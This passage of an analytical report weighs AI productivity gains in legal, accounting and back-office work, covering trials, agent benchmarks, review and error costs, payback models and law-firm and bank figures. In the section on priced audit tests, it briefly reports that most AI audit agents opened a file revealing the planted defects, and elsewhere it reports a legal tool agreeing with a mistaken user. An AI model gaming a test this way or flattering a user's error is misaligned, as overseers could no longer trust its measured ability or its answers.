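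The document result is close to the 26% and 30% time savings from the legal checking trials, though the participants in Ireland reported their own times. The data result is more worrying for back offices, where much of the work involves figures. Models have improved a great deal since that trial and would probably do better now, but a firm still can't assume that time saved reading contracts will carry over to a task such as reconciling accounts.

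Financial analysts are not back-office staff, but evidence on their work suggests that measuring only speed and detail can miss a loss of accuracy. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) tracks their reports after the data company FactSet introduced an AI tool, Mercury, in December 2023. Reports associated with FactSet drew on more sources, covered more topics and came out more promptly, but the analysts' forecasts became less accurate relative to others. The decline was concentrated among analysts who had the most information to process. The paper attributes it to AI supplying material faster than people could check and combine it. Its tests found little support for two other explanations, that the information was poorer or that analysts had skimped on review to publish sooner. Analysts and their employers chose their own data suppliers, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would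 provide.

*AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (2025) uses an insurer's system logs to measure how well claim handlers had been doing, as a baseline for judging the company's AI. Handlers had found "claim parts", components of a claim that investigators may want to look into, in 68 of 3,743 claims, or 1.82%. The company's experts thought this was far too low, and finding more was a main reason for the project. The logs give a good baseline for output, but there is no comparison group, and finding more claim parts would not show that the AI saved time. Investigators opened cases on 21 of the 68, or 31%. If AI raised the share of claims with a claim part to 10%, and investigators kept opening cases at the same rate, they would have about 115 cases instead of 21. The insurer might recover more money, but it would also need more investigators.

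Surveys that a vendor promotes are even weaker evidence. CPA Practice Advisor's *Accountants Who Collaborate with AI See Real Benefits* covers a University of Georgia study through FloQast, which sells accounting software. FloQast's chief executive said the findings confirmed what the company had been seeing, and listed benefits such as efficiency and a better work-life balance. Accountants may well feel these benefits, and their opinions matter if a firm wants to keep its staff, but those opinions don't measure how many hours the software saves.

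Case studies of invoice handling often give the share of invoices that software processes without a person. This share is nearly always larger than the share of time saved, because the software takes the easy invoices. Suppose a clerk handles 1,000 invoices a month. Of these, 800 match their purchase orders and take two minutes each, and 200 have a wrong price or a missing order number and take 15 minutes each, for a total of 4,600 minutes. If software takes over the 800 easy invoices, the vendor can correctly advertise 80% automation, but the clerk saves 1,600 minutes, or 35% of the total.

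Payment exceptions are an extreme version of this problem. Most payments already go through automatically, and staff spend their time on the few that fail, for instance because the name and account number do not match. Raising the automatic pass rate could save almost no labour if the remaining exceptions are the hard ones, so the useful measure is total staff time spent on exceptions. A bank can speed up customer identity checks just by approving more people, so it should also measure their quality by tracking the share of problem customers it catches.

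CFO Dive credits robotic process automation with fewer errors and greater efficiency in data entry and reconciliation, but gives no amounts. To measure the efficiency gain, a firm would need to count the hours of everyone involved before and after, including whoever repairs the robot when a screen changes, and compare the change with that of a similar team that does not yet have the robot. Without that comparison, a quiet month or a simpler mix of invoices will look like a gain from the software.

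### Why workplace gains are smaller than gains in trials

*AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that productivity gains from generative AI usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled trials and from 15% to 30% in field experiments at real workplaces. Natural experiments, which use events such as the staggered arrival of a tool, generally show even smaller gains. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two ranges and notes outliers at both ends, but it takes the ranges from a review of studies, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

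The review's ranges mix reductions in time, such as the 22% average for law students with GPT-4, with other measures of output. If the ranges are productivity gains, the formula g/(1+g), where g is the gain, converts 20–60% into time savings of 17–38%, and 15–30% into 13–23%. If some of the figures are already time savings, those conversions are too low. The workplace figures are smaller either way.

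Research on programmers shows a wider gap between laboratory and workplace results. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools studies by setting. In laboratory experiments the effect was 0.73 standard deviations, which would put the average programmer with AI ahead of about 77% of those without it. In companies the effect was 0.19, or ahead of about 58%, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.448). The workplace studies were too few or too varied to pin down an effect of that size, so AI may still help programmers at work. The results of field studies in customer service and office work look better.

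Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. Of the 18 controlled studies in the review, only five used complex tasks. In one of the best known, by Noy and Zhang, college-educated professionals did short writing assignments about 40% faster with ChatGPT, and most handed in its text with little or no editing. That is acceptable in an experiment, where an error in a press release has no consequences, but a bookkeeper whose entries feed a tax return has to check them against receipts.

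Real jobs also contain work that the tool does not touch. The meta-analysis points to coordination, old systems and quality assurance in programming, and bookkeepers have their own version in the form of late documents and clients who don't reply. Choi and Xie's accountants used AI mainly for bookkeeping and hardly at all for audit, tax strategy or valuation, according to Murray. A trial that times only the categorising of transactions leaves out all of that. (The productivity figures that banks publish for whole divisions have a different problem, since they depend on what a bank does with the time.)

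Workplace averages also include people who hardly use the tool. If AI makes users 40% more productive but only half the staff use it, the average gain is 20%. Some good workers do worse with AI. In a randomised experiment with Alibaba's customer-service staff, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, while repeat contacts barely changed. Top performers, who were handling several chats at once, spent more time away from each chat when they used the assistant. They also replied more slowly in the later stages of a chat, and more of their customers soon contacted support again.

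Workplace figures are not always more accurate, because a field comparison without random assignment can overstate the gain. Choi and Xie's 55% is well above the usual workplace range, and the rough correction for billable hours lowers it to 28%, near the top of that range. The range is based on little evidence from finance. For simple tasks, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues identified three field experiments, one in telemarketing, one in customer support and one among general office workers.

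For a first estimate, a finance department could apply the workplace range of 15–30% productivity gains to the hours the tool covers. If data entry and reconciliation take 20 hours of a bookkeeper's week, this would save 2.6 to 4.6 hours. Choi and Xie's estimate of about 3.5 hours falls within that range, which mildly supports both figures, although they concern different workers and the 20 hours is an assumption. Most of the underlying studies tested tools from 2023 and 2024, so current agents may save more on data entry, especially where they can fetch the receipts themselves.

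## Deducting the cost of checking and errors, and calculating the return

The time savings reported in trials usually leave out the cost of a supervisor's review and of mistakes that get through. Gaetano (2026) reports in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* that checking AI's work already reduces the time it saves. The remaining savings depend on how often the system errs, how long a person needs to find and fix the errors, and what an unnoticed error costs. The firm then has to turn the freed hours into money, and on ordinary assumptions this step affects the return more than the error rate does.

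### Invented citations in legal research

The most notorious AI error in law is inventing court cases. A New York lawyer filed a brief full of invented cases in 2023, and lawyers have kept filing such briefs since. The usual figures for how often research tools make errors come from Magesh and others, who tested GPT-4 and specialised products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. According to Kieslich and colleagues' summary, the best specialised tool hallucinated in 17% of queries, and GPT-4 gave inaccurate answers in 43%.

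Many of these errors were subtler than an invented case. Magesh and others traced them to four causes: the tool failed to retrieve the most relevant sources, cited a source that did not fit the question, agreed with a mistaken user, or reasoned badly. A paralegal who only checks that each cited case exists would catch few of these errors. Someone has to read the case, which takes much longer.

The 2024 rates are out of date, and newer evidence is less direct. Schwarcz and colleagues found that students using the research tool Vincent AI did not hand in more hallucinations than students without AI. But the students had a chance to correct their work first, so the tool's own error rate may be higher. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US law questions in October 2025. The market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s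 benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the test provides no rates for them.

A firm can estimate its own tool's error rate by checking a random sample of citations. The sample needs to be large, because even if 200 citations all turn out to be sound, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one bad one.

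### Complete legal tasks

Agents now attempt whole legal jobs, in which research is only one step. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, published its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. In each task, the agent receives an instruction and a client's files and must produce a finished piece of work for review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). One example is a report on which of a company's contracts restrict a change of owner. The benchmark has over 1,200 tasks and 75,000 grading criteria, or about 62 per task (Baruo, 2026, *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*). An agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion.

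In May, the leading models completed under 10% of the tasks. In July, Claude Fable 5 completed 14.2% of a private set of 120 tasks, and 13 of the 28 models completed none (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). In Vals AI's October 2026 run, the leading model completed about a quarter (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, 2026). By 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.1% (Vals AI, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026). These runs used different graders and different software around the models, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but progress has clearly been fast.

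Gemini 4 Argon also met 96.3% of the individual criteria. Both scores are accurate, but a business case that quotes only one will mislead. At 62 criteria a task, 96.3% leaves about two unmet on average, or about three in each task that fails. A lawyer who receives a failed report has nearly complete work, but must check all of it to find what is missing.

### Why high accuracy produces few finished tasks

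Suppose a task has seven criteria, and an agent meets each one 83% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all seven only 27% of the time (0.83⁷), so almost three-quarters of its work would be faulty. If a longer task had 62 independent criteria and the agent met each one 96.3% of the time, it would meet all of them only about 10% of the time.

The actual figure, 27.1%, is higher because errors cluster. If some tasks are confusing and collect many failures, more of the other tasks have none. The comparison is similar in other tests. For accounting, the table uses the benchmark by Benchek and colleagues, which averages 13.7 criteria per task.

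| Test and leading model | Criteria met | Tasks fully right | Tasks fully right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, July 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 93.6% | 14.2% | about 2% |
| Legal, November 2026 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 96.3% | 27.1% | about 10% |
| Accounting, July 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 56.4% | 9.5% | under 0.1% |

The last column assumes that the private legal tasks have as many criteria as the benchmark as a whole.

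The stronger models' results in Vals AI's run look roughly as if each task had 35 independent criteria. On that basis, an agent would need to meet about 99.7% of criteria to complete nine tasks in ten. Small gains in accuracy can also greatly raise the share of tasks completed. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and completed 16.3% of the tasks, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 1.7 percentage points higher on criteria and almost 11 points higher on completed tasks.

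All-or-nothing scoring also means that one grading mistake can fail a perfect answer. The model that graded the accounting benchmark wrongly rejected 21 of the 820 criteria that experts considered met, or 2.6%. If those mistakes were spread evenly, it would reject about 30% of perfect answers to a task of average length. The latest revision of Harvey's benchmark removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Those criteria may have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. So agents are probably somewhat better at finishing work than these scores suggest.

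Clustered errors are easier to catch if the firm can tell where the clusters are. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 invoices. If they are all in 20 invoices from one supplier, a clerk who knows this can check 20 invoices instead of 1,000. A clerk who doesn't know this and checks a random 5% of the batch has about a one in three chance of missing all 20.

Running the agent again doesn't solve this. Claude Fable 5 fully solved 9.5% of accounting tasks on the first attempt. If its chances had been the same on every task, it would have solved 55% of them at least once in eight tries, but it solved 20.1%. It solved 1.9% all eight times. Most of the tasks were beyond its reach, and on 93 of the 160, no model got a fully correct result in any run.

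### Closing a company's books

Accounting errors can accumulate because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. In 2025 the research group Penrose gave AI models a year of financial records from a real software company and compared their books with an accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month's close, but more than 15% out, or about half a million dollars, later in the year. A 1% error compounding each month would reach only about 13% after twelve months. The models seem to have made matters worse as they went, since they sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data and then struggled to undo their mistakes.

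Today's models would probably make fewer errors at first, but any they did make would still carry forward. An accountant who checks the books every month might fix a wrong entry in 15 minutes. If nobody checks until December, the same entry may have affected eleven sets of monthly reports.

Tests of a single month-end now give mixed results. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the current version of Benchek and colleagues' benchmark, reports a top score of 71.5% of criteria, up from 56.4% in July. The benchmark has since shrunk from 160 tasks to 100, which may explain part of the rise. Mercor, which built the benchmark, still concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

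However, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test on simpler tasks from the same source. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, averaging five and a half years' experience, to work through four month-end scenarios. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. The model took under ten minutes each time, and most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

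The two results are compatible. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the sets on which three leading models did worst, so their scores understate how well agents would do in an ordinary month. Barton's tasks were simplified and well defined, which suits a model. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and could lose most of their marks by overlooking one number. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. Also, 20 perfect attempts at four tasks don't prove that the failure rate is near zero. Even with 20 different tasks, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

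Published accuracy figures for single transactions come mostly from companies that sell accounting software. Digits reported in 2025 that no general-purpose model exceeded 70% accuracy in classifying transactions. In its newer test of 2,000 transactions, the best such model reached 81%, or 87% with added tools (*Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*). DualEntry, another vendor, reports about 76% to 80% accuracy for several current models on 101 short accounting tasks. Both companies want to show that a general model is not enough without their product, so these figures may be a little low. Even at 87% accuracy, a bookkeeper with 500 transactions a month would have 65 to correct.

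### The errors are hard to see

The amount of checking depends on the type of error as well as the number of errors. A wrong total is easy to find because the columns do not add up, but the strongest agents now make few such mistakes. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, 85% of the leading agents' faulty attempts came from misreading the instructions or poor professional judgement, and 13% came from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. One kind of misreading was to pay staff a full month's salary twice a month, which would double the wage bill even if the spreadsheet had no formula errors.

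Benchek and colleagues found the same pattern in 74 poor attempts by the three best models. None of the failures came from misusing the software, and reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of each model's failures. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In another task, on a law firm's own accounts, Muse Spark 1.1 confirmed that two balances agreed at zero but missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees that the firm should have recorded in that account and had recorded elsewhere.

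A reviewer can find errors like these only by going back to the letter, contract or invoice, which means redoing much of the original work. Better models could therefore make fewer errors without making review much faster. A firm will underestimate review time if it bases its estimate on watching someone skim the output.

Human reviewers also miss some AI errors, according to early evidence from Choi and Xie's study, reported by Stanford GSB. In *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026), one in four executives admit that AI errors in financial reporting have reached people outside the company. That shows the problem is common among companies, but it doesn't give an error rate, because a company with one error in a thousand reports counts the same as one with fifty.

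### Putting a price on errors

Error rates count all errors equally, but a miscoded lunch and a missed tax liability cost very different amounts. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, built a test that scores AI auditors in money. They generated a year of accounts for fictional Brazilian companies and planted defects in them. The test sets the cost of a missed defect at the fine under Brazilian law, in many cases multiplied by the chance that the tax authority audits the company. A false alarm costs 250 reais, for the time a professional spends following it up.

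In the first experiment, ordinary rule-based software lost an average of 9,140 reais per company. The better of two AI agents lost 12,331, and an auditor who reported nothing would have lost 24,360. The agent found 58% of the defects that required judgement, which the rules could not detect. But it missed 42% of the simple defects, nearly all of which the rules caught. These agents could open a file with information about the planted defects, and most of those examined did, so their real ability may be lower.

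The ranking also depended on the assumed chance of an audit. At 5%, the agent was clearly worse than the rules, by 5,087 reais per company. At 40%, it was better by 3,329 reais, though that lead could be due to chance. The agents' work was the same in both cases, and only the expected cost of a missed defect changed.

A later experiment added an agent's findings to those of a stronger set of rules. Across 60 companies, the agent contributed 9 correct findings and 123 false alarms. It lowered the average loss by 679 reais, because a few of the correct findings were worth a great deal, but it raised the loss in 45 of the 54 companies where it made a difference. The average gain would disappear if a false alarm cost more than about 581 reais. Using an AI model only to read the scanned pages, and leaving the auditing to the rules, cost less than the combination in 54 companies and never cost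 more. The companies were fictional, and Theodoro and Theodoro call the experiment exploratory, but it suggests that a firm should compare an agent with good conventional software as well as with a clerk.

### The cost of one item

The cost of processing one item with AI, such as an invoice or a document, is:

cost per item = software cost + wage × (review time + share corrected × correction time) + extra missed errors × loss per error

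The software cost covers every run, including those whose output the firm throws away. Review time applies to every item a person looks at, and correction time only to the share that needs fixing. Time spent on false alarms counts as either review or correction time. "Extra" missed errors are those beyond the number that would have been missed by hand. This number can be negative, as it would have been for the students in the default-judgment trial, who usually caught more defects with AI than without.

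Software cost varies widely between models and is often a smaller problem than checking and errors. In Vals AI's run, Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 per legal task, while Muse Ember cost $0.12 and completed almost as many tasks. At $40 an hour, $10.55 buys 16 minutes of review, which is probably less than a lawyer needs to check a long report. Long agent runs can cost more. On the accounting benchmark, which had a limit of $50 a task, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $32.36 per task, or about 48 minutes of a typical accountant's pay. Within any given budget, agents also tended to score worse on the tasks that cost more to run, because those tasks were harder. The tasks with the highest software costs are therefore also likely to be the ones that need correction.

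Leaving out the cost of checking and errors can make AI look much cheaper than it is. Barton reports a cost of $0.21 for each criterion that Claude Opus 5 met, against $10.35 for the accountants, a ratio of 49 to 1. This is a fair comparison of production costs in a test where somebody already knew the answers, but at work nobody does. If an accountant spent one minute checking each criterion, at the median wage, the cost of using AI would rise from $0.21 to $0.88 and the ratio would fall to about 12 to 1. AI would still be far cheaper, but checking would make up about three quarters of its cost.

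### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A finance department that processes 100,000 items a year is considering an AI tool. Processing an item by hand takes 12 minutes, and labor costs $40 an hour.

| Cost per item | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Processing by a clerk (12 minutes) | $8.00 | – |
| Software | – | $0.50 |
| Review (3 minutes) | – | $2.00 |
| Correction (10% of items, 15 minutes each) | – | $1.00 |
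| Extra missed errors (1 in 200 items, $200 each) | – | $1.00 |
| Total | $8.00 | $4.50 |

The tool saves $3.50 an item, or $350,000 a year. Maintenance costs $50,000 a year, which leaves a net gain of $300,000 a year. Installation costs $500,000, so the payback period is 500,000/300,000 years, or 20 months.

Review and correction take an average of 4.5 minutes an item, so the tool saves 7.5 of the original 12 minutes. Over 100,000 items, that is 12,500 hours, or about seven full-time posts at 1,800 working hours a year. That time is worth $500,000 at $40 an hour, but so far it is only freed capacity. Labour costs rarely fall by the full value of the hours saved.

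Suppose 40% of the freed labour becomes cash, or $200,000 a year. The department still pays $50,000 for software, $100,000 for missed errors and $50,000 for maintenance, which also total $200,000. The net gain is zero, so the tool never pays back the $500,000.

Whether 40% is realistic depends on how the work is organised. If eleven clerks do nothing but process these items, the department can manage with four or five. If 50 clerks each spend part of their week on them, each gets back five to six hours, and no post becomes unnecessary. The clerks may use the time well, for instance to chase unpaid invoices, but the wage bill stays the same. To save cash, a manager has to rearrange the work so that the spare hours add up to whole posts, or cut something the department buys by the hour, such as overtime, temporary staff or outsourced processing.

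The department could also wait for people to leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections imply that about 9% of bookkeeping clerks retire or leave the occupation each year. At that rate, a department of 50 would lose nearly five a year, so it could give up seven posts in about 18 months without dismissing anyone. Until then, it would be paying for both the tool and the clerks still in those posts. If the posts disappeared evenly over the 18 months, the payback period would be about 35 months instead of 20, even though all of the freed labour would eventually become cash savings.

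Some benefits, such as faster closing, fewer late payments and better records, may never reduce the wage bill, but an employer might reasonably buy the tool for them. The business case should then estimate their value in money directly, rather than count the hours saved as if the firm had stopped paying for them.

### Which assumption matters most

The yearly net gain, with the share of freed labour that becomes cash included, is:

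items × (cash share × wage × time freed per item − software cost − cost of extra missed errors) − maintenance

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time and keeps the rest of the example the same. A change in the error rate applies to both the share of items corrected and the errors missed.

| Assumption changed | Net gain per year | Payback period |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | 20 months |
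| Error rate halves | $400,000 | 15 months |
| Error rate doubles | $100,000 | 5 years |
| 200,000 items a year | $650,000 | 9 months |
| 50,000 items a year | $125,000 | 4 years |
| 70% of freed labour becomes cash | $150,000 | 40 months |
| 50% of freed labour becomes cash | $50,000 | 10 years |
| 40% of freed labour becomes cash | $0 | Never |
| 70% becomes cash and error rate doubles | −$20,000 | Never |

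The cash share has the largest effect on the payback period. A 10% fall in the cash share lengthens payback from 20 months to 24, compared with about 23 for a 10% fall in volume and about 21 for a 10% rise in the error rate. The cash share is also the number a buyer is least likely to have measured. A buyer can measure the error rate in a pilot and knows how many invoices it handles, but the cash share depends on staffing decisions that managers may not have made yet.

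The example assumes that a missed error costs $200, which might be reasonable for a wrongly paid invoice. At $800, with everything else unchanged, the tool would never pay back, even if all the freed labour became cash. Some legal errors cost far more than that, such as sending the other side a document that contains confidential legal advice. For such work, the cost and frequency of missed errors probably matter more than the cash share, so the department should estimate them first.

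The bottom row of the table is perhaps the most useful for a buyer. Neither of its two assumptions is extreme, and a project could still earn a return under either one alone. Business cases usually vary one assumption at a time, so they don't show how easily two modest disappointments together can wipe out the return.

### How a business case misleads

Most inflated business cases leave something out of the formula or fill in a term with the wrong number. The common ways are:

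- Counting all the freed hours as money. The test is to ask which line of the budget will fall, by how much and in which month.
- Pricing the reviewer at the clerk's wage. If the people who review and correct the work in the example earn $60 an hour instead of $40, the payback period doubles to 40 months.
- Quoting accuracy per field. If a tool reads each field on an invoice correctly 98% of the time, and an invoice has ten fields, about 18% of invoices will contain an error if the errors are independent. If they cluster, fewer will.
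- Assuming that review will get quicker as staff come to trust the tool. Cutting it from three minutes to one saves $1.33 an item. One more missed error in every 150 items would cancel the saving, and a pilot that ends before staff relax won't detect it.
- Leaving out rare, large errors. An error that costs $40,000 and occurs once in 20,000 items adds $2 to the cost of each item. A pilot of 1,000 items has about a 95% chance of not seeing one.
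- Comparing the tool only with manual work. A few more rules in the existing software might deliver most of the saving, as they did in Theodoro and Theodoro's test.
- Running the pilot on tidy items, with staff who volunteered. Both make the time saved look larger than it will be across the department.
- Assuming that people make no mistakes. This one makes AI look worse than it is. Courts wrongly granted some of the default judgments that Worledge and colleagues audited, and Barton's accountants missed most of the points on their tests. The number to use is the difference between the errors that get through with AI and those that get through now, so the firm has to measure its current error rate before it installs anything.
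- Relying on old error rates. The leading score on Harvey's benchmark went from under 10% to 27% in about six months. A project that failed on last year's figures may deserve a second look, and one that a firm has already approved needs a new measurement whenever the vendor changes the model, because a better average can still come with new kinds of error.

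## Finding the gain in the accounts of law firms and banks

The gain from AI is hard to find in the published accounts of large law firms and banks. The biggest US law firms and JPMorgan, the biggest US bank, have reported strong growth, but higher prices and busy financial markets seem to explain most of it. A tool can also save a lot of time without adding to profit. Clients who pay by the hour pay for fewer hours, and competition can push down fixed fees too. Staff may fill the freed time with other work, and the technology costs money to buy and run.

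### Hourly billing and fixed fees

In an invented example, a junior lawyer at a law firm takes 20 hours to review a set of contracts. The firm pays the lawyer $150 an hour. It charges the client either $400 an hour or a fixed fee of $8,000, which come to the same amount without AI. After the lawyer's pay, the firm makes $5,000, ignoring rent and other overheads. An AI tool that costs $100 then cuts the work to 14 hours, a saving of 30%, which is about what the trials on searching legal documents found.

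| Outcome | Profit, billed by the hour | Profit, fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| AI, and the freed hours go unused | $2,500 | $4,900 |
| AI, and the firm stops paying for the freed hours | $3,400 | $5,800 |
| AI, and the firm bills the freed hours to another client | $4,900 | $7,300 |

Under hourly billing, the firm loses by using AI in every case, but it loses much less when other clients are waiting for its time. Under a fixed fee, it gains unless the freed hours go unused.

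Who gets the gain depends on how the firm bills. If the firm stops paying for the six hours, the tool saves $900 in pay and costs $100, a net gain of $800. The firm keeps all of this under a fixed fee. Under hourly billing, the client saves $2,400 and the firm's profit falls by $1,600, so their combined gain is still $800.

A firm that bills by the hour can protect its profit by raising its rate. If the freed hours go unused, it would have to charge about $579 an hour, or 45% more, to make the same profit as before. The client's bill would rise by only $100, but the firm might struggle to explain the new rate. A fixed fee protects the firm only until a rival gets the same tool. The rival could offer to do the review for $7,200, stop paying for the freed hours and still make $5,000, and the $800 would go to the client.

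Some clients also restrict the use of AI on their work, through their guidelines for outside lawyers or instructions on a particular matter. A firm that does mostly restricted work can save little with AI, no matter how good its tools are.

### Growth at the largest law firms

Zhang and colleagues have assembled the most useful US data on this. Gross revenue at the 100 largest law firms rose 13% in 2025. Billable hours rose only 0.1% at the 50 of those firms for which they had data, while the largest firms' rates rose about 9%. Hours and rates together account for roughly 9 of the 13 percentage points. The rest may come from differences between the two samples, because the revenue figure covers all 100 firms, including their offices abroad and non-hourly fees.

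Demand grew more at cheaper firms. Hours at midsize firms rose about 5% in the second half of 2025, and hours across a wider group of large firms rose 1.9% over the year. Standard rates were above $1,000 an hour at the most expensive firms and about $600 elsewhere, so a client can save a lot by moving routine work to a cheaper firm.

AI may have saved time at the largest firms even though their hours were flat. If they did 10% more work and each piece took 9% fewer hours, total hours would barely change. The 13% growth doesn't show that AI made the firms money, because a firm could have raised its rates without using AI.

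Zhang and colleagues propose that AI affects an expensive firm mostly by improving its cheaper competitors. Clients move the work that is easiest to move to those competitors. The expensive firm keeps the clients and matters that are least sensitive to price, and it can charge them more.

In their model, the most profitable price depends on how quickly a firm loses work as it charges more. Suppose a firm loses 0.2% of its high-stakes work and 0.5% of its routine work for each extra dollar an hour it charges. If the firm does not use AI itself, its best markup over cost is one divided by the average of these two rates, weighted by how much of each kind of work it does. With equal amounts of both, the average is 0.35% and the best markup is 1/0.0035, or about $286 an hour. If routine work shrinks to a fifth of the total, the average falls to 0.26% and the best markup rises to about $385, though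 the firm does less work overall.

The average rate can also rise when no client pays a higher rate. Suppose a firm sells 50 hours of high-stakes work at $1,200 an hour and 50 hours of routine work at $800, for $100,000 in all. If it loses 20 routine hours and gains 20 high-stakes ones, it still works 100 hours at the same prices, but its revenue rises 8% to $108,000. Readers cannot tell from published averages how much of an increase comes from this kind of change in mix and how much from higher prices.

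The weakest part of the explanation is the link between price and AI. The model assumes that clients care least about price in the matters where they forbid AI. This is plausible, since clients worry most about errors when the stakes are high, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as something still to test. They also have no data on which clients allowed AI.

Several of the trends are older than generative AI:

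- Corporate clients were already moving work to cheaper firms before 2022.
- The share of privately employed lawyers who work outside law firms, mostly in companies' own legal departments, rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, and was 29.0% in 2024. Clients could in principle keep the gain from AI by doing more of their own legal work, but up to 2024 there is no clear sign of a shift in employment. That is probably too early to see the effect of current agents.
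- Adjusted for inflation, revenue at the 100 largest firms was already about 10% above its pre-pandemic trend during the boom in company deals in 2021. In 2025 it was 11.4% above.
- Tax, bankruptcy and patent work had fallen behind other practices by 2022.

If AI were taking work away from large firms, hours should have fallen most after 2022 in the practices where AI is best. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's scores on legal tasks with large firms' billable hours in eight practices. The scores had a correlation of −0.65 with hours in 2022 relative to 2019, but only −0.36 with the change in hours from 2022 to 2025. So the practices where AI now does best had mostly fallen behind before firms could have used it. Eight practices is a very small sample, and the correlations don't rule out an effect of AI, but they are a good reason not to attribute the whole difference in hours between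 practices to AI.

Among 41 law firms, those that junior lawyers rated highest for bringing AI into their work averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, while those rated lowest averaged $1.61 million. This doesn't show that AI lowers revenue, because firms that charge less may have more reason to adopt it. But it does make it harder to argue that AI produced the largest firms' growth.

All three researchers work for micro1, which sells AI evaluation and publishes three of the benchmarks they use to argue that AI cannot yet reliably complete complex legal work. That part of the paper deserves more caution because an evaluation company benefits if buyers think AI is important and hard to trust. The figures on revenue, employment and court cases come from government records and industry surveys and do not depend on the benchmarks.

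### People who go to court without a lawyer

Some of the gain from AI may never appear in a law firm's accounts, because people can use a chatbot to write a complaint and file it themselves. In US federal courts, the share of civil cases (excluding those brought by prisoners) in which a party represented themselves stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. It was 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

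Zhang and colleagues used difference-in-differences to check whether something else in the courts had caused the rise. They compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. A change in filing fees or a backlog in one district should affect both groups, but prisoners probably have much less access to chatbots. Relative to prisoners' petitions, self-representation in ordinary cases was 0.3 percentage points higher in 2023 than in 2022, 1.5 points higher in 2024 and 6.6 points higher in 2025. It was already rising relative to prisoners' petitions before 2022, and adjusting for that trend reduces the 2025 estimate to 5.7 points.

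Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group because about nine in ten have always represented themselves, so that share has little room to rise. The self-represented share in ordinary cases rose by 5.2 points between 2022 and 2025, less than the estimated 6.6 points, so part of the estimate appears to come from a fall among prisoners. Even so, the rise in ordinary cases is far larger than any change in the previous two decades.

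The differences between types of case also point towards AI. Self-representation by plaintiffs rose from 26% to 38% in civil rights cases, where the plaintiff usually has to write a complaint from scratch. It rose by only 2.5 percentage points in contract cases, and fell in appeals over social security benefits, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where the form is one page long.

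People using AI to represent themselves have probably taken little income from lawyers so far. Between 2022 and 2025, ordinary cases with a self-represented party rose by 86%, from 22,234 to 41,377, but cases in which everyone had a lawyer also rose, by 21%. Real household spending on legal services was 12.1% above its old trend in 2025. Many of the people filing alone may not have gone to court without AI. They gain if their cases succeed, though Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

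### JPMorgan's productivity and staffing figures

JPMorgan tells investors more about its back office than most companies do. The slides from its February investor event, included in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2026), compare 2025 with 2024.

| Measure | Change in 2025 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts per operations employee | +6% | Consumer bank |
| Fraud cost per $100 of sales | −11% | Consumer bank |
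| Operations staff | −4% | Whole bank |
| Support staff | −2% | Whole bank |
| Technology staff | +1% | Whole bank |
| Client-facing staff and their direct support | +4% | Whole bank |
| All employees | About 0% | Whole bank |

Handling 6% more accounts per employee means using 5.7% less labour per account. That is well below the 13% to 23% time savings implied by the workplace studies in the previous sections, as one would expect for a figure that covers a whole department instead of only the tasks a tool helps with. The number of customers rose 3% in 2025. If accounts rose by the same percentage, the consumer bank would have needed only 2.8% fewer operations staff, because serving the new accounts would have taken about half the labour saved.

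The fraud figure is less relevant to clerical work than it looks. It is the money lost to fraud plus the direct cost of dealing with it, divided by sales. It could fall because the bank blocked more fraud, because staff worked faster or because customers spent more. If the total cost of fraud had stayed the same and sales had risen 12%, the figure would have fallen by 11%. Jeremy Barnum, the bank's finance chief, said at the event that machine learning had been improving fraud detection for many years, so language models may have contributed little to the improvement.

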